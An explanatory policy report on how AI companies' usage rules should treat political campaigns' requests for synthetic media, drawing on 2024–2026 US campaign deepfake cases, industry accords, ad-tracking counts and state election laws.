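# How AI Usage Policies Should Treat Synthetic Media Requests from Political Campaigns

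## Campaigns, AI tools and the rules companies write

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that people make or substantially alter with generative AI, software that produces new material in response to a request. Political campaigns use them to create scenes that would cost too much to film, to translate a candidate's speech into another language, to mock an opponent and, sometimes, to show that opponent saying or doing something they never said or did on camera. This last kind is called a deepfake when it looks real. The companies that build generative AI models publish usage policies, which are rules on what customers may do with the models, and several have written rules specifically for elections.

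AI companies' private rules can restrict more than the law does. A company can refuse a request that no statute forbids, before any advertisement exists. These rules carry unusual weight in the United States, where no federal law deals specifically with AI-generated political ads, as Solender pointed out in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026).

### From request to voter

In a hypothetical case, a Senate campaign wants a thirty-second ad about its opponent's spending. Its media consultant decides to open with the opponent at a lavish dinner, but no such footage exists. The consultant generates a picture from a description in one AI tool, animates it in a second, uses a third to read the script in a cloned voice, and edits the results together with a few seconds of real news footage. The campaign approves the ad, buys airtime and uploads the same file to social media.

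The model provider is the company that built the model behind the image tool. It receives the request and can refuse to generate the picture. OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before the 2024 US election. A provider can also suspend the account or add provenance data to the file, meaning metadata or an invisible watermark recording that AI made it. But the provider usually lacks context. The account may belong to a freelancer, and the request may mention only a man in a grey suit at a restaurant table. Once the file leaves, the provider does not know what voice is added with another company's tool, or whether the editor includes a disclaimer, the notice telling viewers that an ad contains AI-generated material. OpenAI's figure shows the difficulty, since it does not distinguish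 requests made by campaigns from those made by people amusing themselves.

A refusal also applies only to the company that makes it, so a consultant who is refused can try another company's tool. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes a test in which the Tow Center, a journalism research group, asked six generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced all fifteen. ChatGPT's image generator produced about half, and OpenAI's video app, Sora, would not show people who had not opted in.

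Another company often operates between the model provider and the campaign, selling an application built on the provider's model. The provider's customer is then the application's developer, and only the developer deals with the campaign. Providers sometimes intervene anyway. In the 2024 presidential race, the campaigns of Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. offered voters chatbot versions of the candidates, and OpenAI suspended both. Kennedy's came back after a switch to another model provider, according to *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025), a study of the 2024 campaigns written for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group in Washington.

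The consultant is the only person in the chain who knows the client, the purpose, the raw material and the final edit. Consultants routinely use AI in this work. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants in which 59 percent of consultants said they used AI at least weekly. Consultants told the news site NOTUS that they use it to draft messages, turn text into voiceovers and generate backgrounds for ads. The association's advocacy director attributed its appeal to efficiency and cost.

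Outsiders can see very little of how campaigns use AI tools. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, matched 12,977 US candidates against federal expense reports and those of four states. They found 129 candidates who reported paying for AI tools, mostly for outreach and logistics, and only four who had paid for tools that generate images or other graphic content. Free tools don't appear in these reports, and a consultant's own subscription is presumably covered by the consultant's fee and not listed separately. Brookings, the research institute, has proposed that the Federal Election Commission make campaigns report their vendors' advertising spending, which would make this use a little more visible.

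An intermediary can hide who is behind a request for synthetic media. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a robocall in a synthetic version of Biden's voice. Tuquero's *‘Not the AI election’* (2024) reports that a political consultant had hired a New Orleans street magician to make the audio, which the magician said took 20 minutes and cost $1. The voice tool's supplier could have seen the magician's request, but that request might have contained no sign of the consultant's involvement.

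Broadcasters and social platforms, by contrast, have the finished advertisement, often with the sponsor's name and the sum paid, but no record of how anyone made it. A platform can label an ad, limit its spread or remove it. In 2024 Meta required political advertisers to declare AI use, and TikTok labelled some AI-generated content automatically. But declarations depend on advertisers' honesty, and automatic labelling works only if the file contains something to detect. In *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project called its own tally of AI-made political ads an undercount because for many ads it is hard to know whether the maker used AI.

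Software that judges only the image does not close the gap. Gueorguieva and her colleagues reviewed 505 posts on X whose images their detector had flagged as AI-generated, and found no disclosure on any of them from the candidate or the platform. But the detector is weak evidence about any single picture. In a check on 340 images, half of them AI-made, it wrongly flagged 5.2% of the whole set, or about one in ten of the genuine images. It flagged only 6.1% of the campaigns' own pictures, which is lower than that error rate, so some of the 505, perhaps many, may be ordinary photographs that needed no label. A platform that relied on a similar tool would face the same doubt about every ad it flagged.

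Voters come last and have the least information. They see the picture, usually a sponsor's name, and perhaps a disclaimer. Dale Leal (2026) reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the AI notice in one ad from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas appeared at the 20-second mark. Anyone who scrolled on before then did not see it.

### The mainstream campaign and the anonymous operator

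A mainstream campaign is a candidate, a registered party, a party committee or an openly identified outside group taking part lawfully in an election. An outside group, such as a US super PAC, spends on an election without being the candidate's own campaign. "Mainstream" refers to a campaign's standing rather than how moderate its views are, so a fringe candidate who registers and signs the advertisements qualifies. A consultant who runs unsigned accounts for a major party falls outside the definition when working on those accounts.

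Campaigns of this kind are identifiable, and the law increasingly requires them to be. Since October 2025, EU rules have required political ads to show who paid, how much, and which election they concern, The Decoder reports. These campaigns are also legally accountable, because a court or regulator can find them. They engage in political advocacy, which free-speech law protects with particular care, including when it uses ridicule and exaggeration.

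The best evidence that being identifiable changes behaviour comes from Taiwan and India. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in the two places around their 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials, political consultants and influencers. Legal fears and the risk to reputation restrained people with a consistent public identity, but did little to restrain troll groups and content farms, which could replace their accounts or worked from abroad. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious on purpose. One consultant described making a candidate's image more cartoonish so that nobody would mistake it for a photograph, and thought the message still got across.

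Daepp and colleagues sort portrayals of candidates by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal flatters or attacks. They use "deepfake" only for hidden attacks, a narrower meaning than usual, and found that these were a small subset of what people made. Interviews are limited evidence here, since creators have reason to describe themselves as scrupulous. The study also makes it harder to separate campaigning from covert influence, because campaigns in India took part in information operations themselves, and a known campaign can hire people who hide their connection to it. One influencer explained that ChatGPT varied the captions enough to keep fact-checkers from spotting sponsored posts.

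Campaigns also refrain from misusing AI only as long as being exposed would hurt them. Jackson and Harper, drawing on 20 interviews with consultants, vendors and others, concluded that most misuse in the 2024 US elections did not come from campaigns. But in December 2025 Harper told Route Fifty that the belief that voters would punish candidates for deepfakes was "crumbling" (*AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns*, 2025).

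An unscrupulous campaign has advantages that a troll farm lacks. It has a motive to mislead people about a specific rival by a specific date, and it can buy an audience. One tracking firm estimated that campaigns and outside groups would spend more than $10 billion on advertising in the 2026 midterm cycle. Covert operators have to build a following from nothing, and OpenAI reported after the 2024 election that it had seen no US election-related operation use its models to attract viral engagement or a lasting audience.

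### The Munich accord, and why rules for covert operations fit badly

AI companies made their fullest joint statement of what they thought they were guarding against in the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, which they announced at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Global*, lists the twenty original signatories. Eight had their own generative models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Stability AI, Inflection AI and ElevenLabs. TikTok, X, Snap and LinkedIn signed as social platforms, and the other eight were Amazon, Adobe, IBM, Arm, Truepic, Nota, McAfee and TrendMicro. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* also lists seven companies that joined later: Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and ZEFR. Midjourney, one of the few image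 generators to appear in candidates' expense reports, is not among the 27.

Under the AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), "Deceptive AI Election Content" means convincing AI-generated audio, video and images of two sorts. Some "deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice, or actions" of candidates, election officials and other key figures. The rest give voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote. The signatories adopted seven goals: prevention, provenance, detection, responsive protection, evaluation, public awareness and resilience. They also made eight commitments, to run through 2024:

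- to develop technology against the risk, such as watermarks and signed metadata;
- to assess their own models for it;
- to seek to detect deceptive content on their platforms;
- to address what they find, with care for satirical and political expression;
- to share tools and practices across the industry;
- to be open with the public about their policies;
- to keep consulting civil society and academics;
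- to support public education.

The accord was voluntary, as OPB noted in *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024), and none of its eight commitments requires a provider to refuse a request.

Parts of this apply easily to campaigns. A false polling date is as harmful from a party as from a stranger. The rest fits less well, starting with the accord's opening claim that the danger lies in the "intentional and undisclosed" making and spreading of such content. A campaign ad normally names its sponsor, unlike a covert operation, but it may conceal that the scene never took place. The super PAC behind a series of 2026 deepfakes of Senator Jon Ossoff was publicly known, but the ads did not disclose the use of AI, and Georgia law did not require them to. It is also unclear how the accord's wording treats a realistic fake with a faint label, which is disclosed in a sense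 but may still mislead.

A rule against fabricated statements would not cover a deepfake that recites a candidate's real words. *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, in The Express Tribune, describes how the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee made a synthetic James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, recite posts he had written years before. The label "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a corner. One ad maker calls the genre "deep-not-so-fake", according to Campaigns & Elections' *Consultants Reckon With the Rise of the ‘Deep-Not-So-Fake’*.

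The accord also leaves out models meant primarily for business-to-business use, which may well include a consultant's professional tools. Investigators looking for covert operations search for patterns such as coordinated accounts, which a campaign making a handful of files under its own name may not show. Penalties also affect a party differently from a troll group, which can open another account when it loses one. A party that loses its tools two weeks before polling day, while its rival keeps access, will say, perhaps rightly, that a private company has intervened in the election.

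### From 2023 to the 2026 midterms

On 25 April 2023, the day Biden announced his re-election campaign, the Republican National Committee responded with a thirty-second video of an imagined second term. The Council on Foreign Relations calls it the first national campaign advertisement made entirely of AI-generated images, and a party representative said it was the committee's first such ad, The National (2023) reported. In January 2024 OpenAI published an election policy that barred applications for political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) set out a similar prohibition on the day of the Munich accord. The flood of deepfakes that many experts expected that year did not arrive. Researchers who spoke to Tuquero attributed this partly to company safeguards and new state laws, and partly to the fact that older methods of misleading people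 still worked well. During 2025 OpenAI and Google relaxed their limits on pictures of public figures, and both released much stronger video generators. In March 2026 Senator Mark Warner wrote to technology companies urging measures against deceptive election content, as Bernard recounted in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026). According to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project's count of AI-made ads rose from 33 in May to 220 by 11 October, after a cycle in which campaigns had spent virtually nothing on them. Closer searching may explain some of that rise, but hardly most of it.

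### What a usage policy has to settle

A company that writes rules for AI use in campaigns must decide who may use its tools. It can serve everyone, refuse all campaign advocacy, or open some functions only to campaigns whose identity it has verified. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) sets limits by task, allowing campaigns internal planning and translation but not what it calls scaled campaign messaging. The company must also decide what an ad may show, including whether an invented scene is acceptable when viewers can tell that it is invented. Real people's faces and voices need a separate rule, because a candidate can consent to being cloned herself but cannot consent for her opponent. For disclosure, the company can require a visible disclaimer, provenance data in the file, or both, and it must make someone responsible for keeping them there through the final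 edit. Finally, to enforce its rules, the company must decide how far to go to find out how a file was used, since it sees only the request, and what action to take against a party or candidate in the middle of an election.

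## What campaigns have made with generative AI

The word "deepfake" covers both an ad in which a senator recites a sentence he really gave to a reporter and an ad in which another senator gets beauty treatments he never had. A company that receives both requests may want to answer them differently, so it has to identify what is false in each. Sometimes only the recording is false, and sometimes the words, the event, or the fact about the candidate that the sponsor wants voters to take away is false too. How real the footage looks is a separate matter, because viewers can recognize a wholly invented scene as fake and still be fooled by a fabricated recording of a real quote.

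Much of what campaigns make with AI is not deceptive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* reviewed uses of AI in 2024 elections around the world, collected by WIRED, and found that half were not deceptive. Press coverage of the 2026 US midterms is a less balanced sample. Reporters mostly write about realistic attacks, so the well-known ads are probably more inflammatory than the average campaign's output.

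### A campaign's own side

Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes an ad from Andrew Cuomo's 2025 independent campaign for mayor of New York City. The ad showed him working as a subway conductor, a stockbroker, a stagehand and a window washer. The footage was fake, but few viewers would have concluded that he had held these jobs. NOTUS reported that the campaign thought the video had won some attention in a saturated media market.

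Other ads showed no real people in their synthetic parts. Harry Dunn, a Democrat running for Congress in Maryland, used a brief shot of men in suits marked "Crypto" and "AIPAC" (the pro-Israel lobbying group) tossing golden basketballs at a carnival game. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, showed a Tooth Fairy who could no longer afford to pay for children's teeth under Governor Kathy Hochul. Actors could have played either scene, and a company concerned about deception has little reason to object to them.

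An ad can mislead voters even when the person it depicts has consented. On 8 February 2026 Jasmine Crockett, then seeking the Democratic nomination for the Senate in Texas, released an ad that ended with her in the middle of a huge crowd. The Texas Tribune (2026) checked the image with Gemini, Google's chatbot, which identified it as made with Google's AI. Blurred faces and body outlines also suggested that it was synthetic, but the video's quality made it impossible to be certain. Her campaign replied that the ad had taken "hundreds of hours of real craft" and did not address whether the crowd was real. Crockett had every right to use her own face, but if the crowd was synthetic, she gave voters false evidence of how many people supported her. A rule that protects only people's likenesses would allow such an ad.

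### Jokes that viewers should recognise

In December 2025, Crockett also posted a video from a parody channel called Diaper Diplomacy, in which she appears as a baby and accuses a baby Donald Trump of rigging Texas elections. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, has posted fakes of Trump and his senior officials crying in handcuffs. Senator John Cornyn of Texas, a Republican, depicted Talarico as a vampire named "Taxula" and the former congressman Beto O'Rourke as a stitched-together "Franken-Beto". Nearly everyone can tell that these scenes are false. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI parodies continue a centuries-old tradition of political satire. He thought their scale, speed and perhaps realism were new, though he admitted it was odd to mention realism when talking about obvious fakes.

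The Texas Republican primary shows how quickly campaigns can move from cartoonish synthetic ads to fairly lifelike ones. In mid-January 2026 the campaign of Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, released an ad of Cornyn, his rival for the nomination, dancing with Crockett. The dance illustrated a claim in Paxton's post that the two had called each other "partner". People in the background had no faces, the dancers moved unnaturally, and small text at the end labelled some of the video satire. Cornyn responded with an ad showing a synthetic Paxton driving a convertible with "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2", a reference to allegations of infidelity. Both ads look like cartoons, but Cornyn's 21 January ad about a third candidate, Wesley Hunt, used polished, fairly lifelike scenes. It mocked Hunt as a "show dog" by showing him with a Pomeranian, and it carried no disclaimer.

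A video by Kat Wall, a candidate for the Texas House, cloned the voice of her Republican opponent, Angelia Orr, and placed Orr alongside deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. Orr's clothes and surroundings closely resembled those of a real interview she had given four years earlier, and the narrator mentioned parody only at the end, though the presence of Putin and Xi made the joke fairly clear. Wall's spokesperson said the campaign's safeguards included using AI only for points it could document. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told the Tribune that many people scrolling quickly mistake parody for the real thing, and that the makers are often happy when they do. An AI company asked for satire therefore has to consider how the result will look to someone who sees only a few seconds of it.

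### Real words in a performance that never happened

On 17 October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's Senate campaign arm, posted a thirty-second video about the government shutdown. In it a synthetic Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate's Democrats, grins and repeats, "Every day gets better for us." The committee created the voice and face and added the repetition. Schumer had said the words to Punchbowl News, a politics site, which published them only as text, according to NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025).

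The ad also left out the rest of the quotation. Schumer went on to say that Democrats had prepared for a fight over health care, and that Republicans had expected them to give in to threats within a day or two. In full, the remark sounds like an assessment of his party's bargaining position. In the ad, a narrator adds that the shutdown is making things worse across America "and Democrats love it." A leaflet with the same six words would mislead in much the same way, so this part of the complaint has little to do with AI.

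The committee used AI to create Schumer's grin. Joanna Rodriguez, the committee's communications director, defended the video by saying that the words were Schumer's own and that voters could now "see and hear how proud he is of his shutdown." But the printed quotation didn't record his tone or expression, so the committee created any pride viewers see in the video. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that the committee could have put the quotation over a photograph, as campaigns often do. The video carried a small, transparent "AI GENERATED" disclaimer in the bottom corner, and YouTube added its own label. NOTUS reported that the video had almost 500,000 views on X by that afternoon, compared with a few thousand for the committee's earlier AI ads.

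A few weeks earlier, Trump had posted a video in which Schumer appears to say that "nobody likes Democrats anymore" while Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, stands by in a cartoon sombrero and moustache. Schumer's words were all invented, but NPR judged the video easy to spot as a fake. A company that judges requests by whether the speaker really said the words will find Trump's video less acceptable than the NRSC's, while one that judges them by how likely they are to fool someone will find the NRSC's less acceptable.

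### Real words with additions, cuts and changes

In March 2026, the NRSC released an 85-second video of a synthetic Talarico reciting the real Talarico's old posts. Most of the posts were from 2021 and dealt with race, religion and transgender issues. In one from 2013, he recalled going to a Planned Parenthood event as a teenager. Between posts, the synthetic Talarico praised them with remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching". Dale's CNN report, *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, found no evidence that the real Talarico ever made these remarks.

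These asides suggest that Talarico still holds the views in his old posts, and the committee had no source for that. A politician may regret a post from five years ago, or may have meant it more narrowly than it sounds, but one who reads it out with delight in an election year evidently stands by it. The Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026), the first report on the video, quoted the committee's description of the posts as "extreme statements". A source familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that the committee had merely visualised Talarico's real words, and had no comment on the remarks it had added.

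A narrator calls the performance a "dramatic reading" at the start and the end, which is a disclaimer of sorts. The words "AI GENERATED" are on screen for almost the whole video, but for more than a minute they are tiny and faint. Farid, who examines fakes professionally, told Dale that he did not notice them when he first looked at the video.

Paxton, who beat Cornyn for the nomination, ran an ad in September 2026 that changed his opponent's words. It showed Talarico scrawling in a Bible with a crayon and reciting a mock Genesis that begins, "In the beginning God was non-binary, and he wasn't a Christian." Gore (2026), in *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity*, found that Talarico had made several of the statements in the ad, but that the campaign had left out the context of some. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* adds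 that the ad combined separate remarks about God, Christianity and biological sex, and altered some of the wording. Blaze Media's *Ken Paxton finally hits back* (2026), a friendly account from a conservative outlet, defended the ad as using Talarico's own words against him, but also called the monologue fictional. Both descriptions are fair, because the ad worked many of Talarico's real remarks into a speech he never gave. Talarico said such ads "are lying about a candidate in this race."

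The difference between the NRSC's method and Paxton's affects how hard it is for an AI company to check a request. A reviewer can compare a verbatim quotation with its source in a few minutes. To check a composite, the reviewer must decide whether the new wording keeps the original meaning. FactCheck.org, which published Gore's findings, needed a long article to do that for one ad.

Changes of this kind can also misstate a policy. In June 2026 Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, posted six ads about Talarico within several days. One shows him rolling out a mat that reads "Everybody is welcome" at the border fence while men with guns and tattoos cheer. Talarico had called for a giant welcome mat at the border "and a lock on the door", but the ad omits the lock. In another he wears a dress and sings a version of "My Favorite Things" that lists "changing the gender of all your offspring"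 as one of his favourites. Viewers could probably tell that he had never performed the song, but they could not learn from the ad that he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors, as Tuquero (2026) reported in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*. The group did not answer Tuquero's questions. Its AI ads had appeared on screens about 1.4 million times on Facebook alone.

### Invented speech

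Some campaigns invent statements for their opponents. Mike Collins, a Republican congressman who wanted to run against Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, used a deepfake in which Ossoff boasted of voting to keep the government shut down and shrugged off the effect on farmers, because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." Collins's spokesperson told Reuters, in a report carried by The Express Tribune, that the campaign would be "at the forefront embracing new tactics" to get around lopsided media coverage. That explains why the campaign used AI, but it doesn't justify inventing Ossoff's contempt for farmers. When the Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Ossoff's campaign whether it would commit to not using deepfakes that fabricate an opponent's words or actions to mislead voters, the campaign said yes.

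In February 2026 the Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, cut synthetic clips of Governor Abigail Spanberger into real footage of her reply to Trump's State of the Union address. The invented lines were crude, with the governor promising "commie socialist Marxism", and on their own they might have passed for a comedy sketch, but the real footage around them makes it harder to see them that way. The case also shows that small local parties now have the means to make such videos.

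Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, used a synthetic version of Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor, in an ad from October 2026. Unusually, the synthetic Shapiro delivers the disclaimer himself, saying that the ad "was created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers." He then says that he fast-tracked data centres in the state after receiving $5 million in political contributions from them. The spoken disclaimer is harder to miss than small text in a corner, but the ad also presents an accusation against Shapiro as his own admission. If a narrator had made the charge, voters would have known to treat it as an opponent's claim. Shapiro's spokesperson called the ad "cheap, dishonest AI bullshit", Solender reported.

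### Invented scenes

In the autumn of 2026, the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC aligned with Senate Republicans, ran ads that show Ossoff getting beauty treatments and joke that he "talks pretty" but has "an ugly record". The group drew on reports of his campaign's spending on hair and makeup but invented the treatments shown on screen. Unlike a cartoon of the same scenes, a realistic video with no disclaimer can pass for footage of the event itself. Ossoff called for the ad to come down immediately.

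In Michigan, a super PAC called Front Line Action made a harsher ad about Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. One scene shows a fake family photograph of him with Hasan Piker, a left-wing podcaster, and four women in niqabs. Another shows El-Sayed, his half-sister and Piker playing a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The ad has a better disclaimer than most, both written and spoken. The group told CNN that the ad was based on El-Sayed's public statements and on records "concerning him and individuals associated with or supportive of his campaign."

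The material cited in the second half of that defence includes what is on record about other people, and the ad links it to the candidate by seating him at the same table. The group presumably paid for the ad to suggest that El-Sayed would have enjoyed such a game. The disclaimer tells viewers that the game did not take place, but it doesn't counter that suggestion.

One of the Blakeman campaign's ads about Hochul carries the on-screen text "We asked AI what a truthful Kathy Hochul ad would look like." It shows her at an upscale dinner, and it shows a man offering her crack outside a police precinct. These scenes seem to illustrate a general charge that she is out of touch and soft on crime, rather than depict any reported event. The text discloses the use of AI, but the word "truthful" weakens that disclosure, even if most people will take it as a joke. According to Solender, disclaimers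 varied on the other AI ads that Blakeman and allied super PACs ran against Hochul. When state Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI ad from a Republican campaign for governor over allegedly missing labels, the Republican said it was satire.

Outrageous scenes give viewers a reason for doubt. In the 2026 Republican primary in Kentucky's 4th district, one ad showed Representative Thomas Massie dining, holding hands and checking into a hotel with the left-wing Democrats Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which anyone who follows politics would find hard to believe. In 2023, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign posted much milder synthetic pictures, of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known scientist during the pandemic. The campaign mixed them with real pictures of the two men and included no disclaimer. These may be the most deceptive of the invented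 scenes described here, because a hug is neither absurd nor funny and the real pictures made the false ones more believable.

Some deepfakes show a person doing nothing. No Going Back PAC, an outside group supporting the Republican Ralph Alvarado in Kentucky's 6th district, used several deepfakes of his opponent, Zach Dembo, and in one of them Dembo only looks at the viewer. In a statement that Solender quoted, Dembo said he had been ready for lies about his record but not about his looks. A rule against invented statements and actions would be hard to apply to that shot.

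The New Hampshire robocall differs from the other cases because it urged people not to vote. A synthetic Biden voice told Democrats to skip the primary, so anyone who acted on it lost a vote, whatever they thought of Biden. Dale notes that the consultant who commissioned it was working for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden. The call therefore came from a known campaign's consultant, though companies tend to associate this kind of message with anonymous operators.

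### How many ads, and whose

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, has published the only running count of AI-made ads in the 2026 cycle that reporters regularly cite. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) contains the first instalment. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) gives the October figures, as does Rogelberg.

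| Count published or running to | Ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads | Ads without a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 52% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 69% |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | 12% | 73% |

The parties' columns include allied groups, and the remaining ads came from independents and from groups campaigning on issues. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) covers the whole cycle and puts the Republican share at 90 percent of the ads. The 90 percent is probably a share of spending, which was already 88 percent Republican in October. About 42 of the 220 ads in October were not Republican, so for Republicans to reach 90 percent of the ads, the total would have had to grow to around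 420 in the last weeks of the campaign, with every new ad a Republican one.

The project's researchers found ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers, using labels from the political ad-tracking firm AdImpact, and having their own coders look for synthetic visuals, which the team then confirmed. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said that these methods catch obvious deepfakes, such as one of Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate in Maine on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash, but miss subtler uses. For example, probably no one would notice a synthetic handshake used in place of stock footage.

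The dollar figures also need care because they are AdImpact's estimates of what sponsors spent to run each identified ad, not of what anyone spent on AI. An ad's full spending counts even if only two seconds of it are synthetic. Videos that a politician posts, as Newsom does, cost nothing to run and presumably add little or nothing to the total, however many people watch them. The $187 million is therefore spending on ads that contained some detectable AI, a much broader category than deepfakes.

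The way the ads were collected affects the disclaimer figures most, and it explains at least part of campaigns' apparent sharp drop in openness over the summer. The published percentages imply that roughly 35 of the 131 ads added between May and September had a disclaimer, and only about nine of the 56 added after that. But the search for disclaimers finds labelled ads by design, and in May the coders who look for unlabelled ones had barely started. As they worked through the backlog, the labelled share was bound to fall somewhat even if campaigns' habits stayed the same. The true share without a disclaimer is probably higher than 73 percent, since unlabelled ads are the easiest to miss. In September, ads without a disclaimer made up 69 percent of the total but 78 percent of the spending, so sponsors spent more per ad on these, on average.

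Reliance on the press could also exaggerate the party gap. Deepfakes of opponents make news, and the NRSC and its allies have made many of them, while a Democrat's use of AI to fill in a background goes unreported. But this is unlikely to explain most of the difference. The October shares imply about 178 Republican ads and 26 Democratic ones, so the parties would be level only if the project had missed about 150 more Democratic ads than Republican ones. Other evidence also suggests that Republicans use AI more. Reuters found this in its review of ads in March, when the Democrats' national committees had not tried to match the NRSC. The consultants' association's 2026 survey found more Republicans than Democrats using AI daily. According to Greenwood, 83 percent of political professionals in that survey used it at least weekly, up from 59 percent the year before.

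Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, attributes the gap to voters' attitudes. He told Rogelberg that Republican leaders have loudly backed the AI industry, so Republican voters are more likely to respond neutrally or favorably to an AI-made ad. If he is right, the gap depends on opinions that are already shifting, and a company that wrote its rules with one party's ads in mind could soon be applying them to the other party's.

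## What election law forbids, requires and leaves open

An AI company that let customers make any campaign ad the law allows would have to apply a different rule in almost every US state, because Congress has passed no statute on AI in political advertising. Congress's first law on deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, took effect in May 2026 and deals with intimate images shared without the subject's consent, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026).

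General laws still apply to these ads. For example, a candidate can sue for defamation over a deepfake, though the case will rarely finish before polling day. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, Shapanka warns campaigns, their vendors and AI developers about the risks of "outdated rules written for other problems."

### Thirty-one states, several kinds of law

MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counted 31 states with laws on election deepfakes in July 2026. Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas ban certain deceptive deepfakes even if they carry a disclaimer, while the other 27 generally allow deepfakes that carry one. The National Conference of State Legislatures also counts 31 states but puts Oregon among those that require disclosure instead of a ban, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements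 go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026).

These totals overstate how much of this law is in force. Courts have permanently blocked laws in California and Hawaii, and in September 2026 a judge found Montana's disclaimer law likely unconstitutional, as MediaPost reported in *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Kansas and Missouri don't require disclosure for AI ads, which ran in the Kansas Senate race and a Missouri House race, according to Higginbotham (2026), in *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri*.

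Louisiana's law, passed in June 2026, is a fairly typical disclosure rule. It requires a clear warning on certain ads that use AI to make a candidate appear to say or do something they didn't. An ad that carries the warning can keep running even if its accusation is false. A sponsor who omits the warning and damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters can face a fine of up to $2,000, two years in prison, or both. The law excludes candidates for federal office, such as those running for Congress. A separate Louisiana law requires campaign callers who use a clone of a public figure's voice to disclose this at the start of the call.

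Colorado also requires the ad's metadata to contain the disclosure, the name of the AI tool, and the date and time when the deepfake was made. Washington requires metadata labels too, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a guide from the law firm Wiley. The campaign has to comply, but that is much easier if the model provider's software writes the information into the file.

Most of these laws apply only to media realistic enough to convince a reasonable person. Many explicitly exempt satire, and most exempt news organisations and platforms. Some states require proof of intent to deceive, while others require only that the distributor should have known the content was fabricated. Laws that apply only near an election usually set a 90-day period.

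Enforcement usually starts with a complaint from someone who has already seen the ad. Under Montana's law, a candidate falsely shown in an unlabelled deepfake can ask a court to stop its distribution, and the state's election regulator can fine the sponsor up to $500 for a first violation. A third violation can be a felony, according to R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. A $500 fine is small compared with the cost of a television campaign, so a court order is probably the bigger threat, if the candidate can get one in time.

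### Texas and its thirty-day window

A 2019 Texas law bans political deepfakes in the 30 days before an election, and a violation is a Class A misdemeanor, Tuquero reports. Adding a disclaimer does not make a banned deepfake legal.

The 2026 general election was on 3 November, so the ban began on 4 October. By then voters had seen several synthetic versions of James Talarico. In March the Republicans' Senate campaign committee posted the one reading out his old posts. Citizens for Sanity released its six ads in June, and Ken Paxton's mock Genesis followed in September. The Republican primary was on 3 March, and Paxton's dancing video and John Cornyn's "show dog" ad both came out in January, again before the ban began. Zelly Martin, who studies communication at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero that much of the damage would already have been done by the time the Texas law applied.

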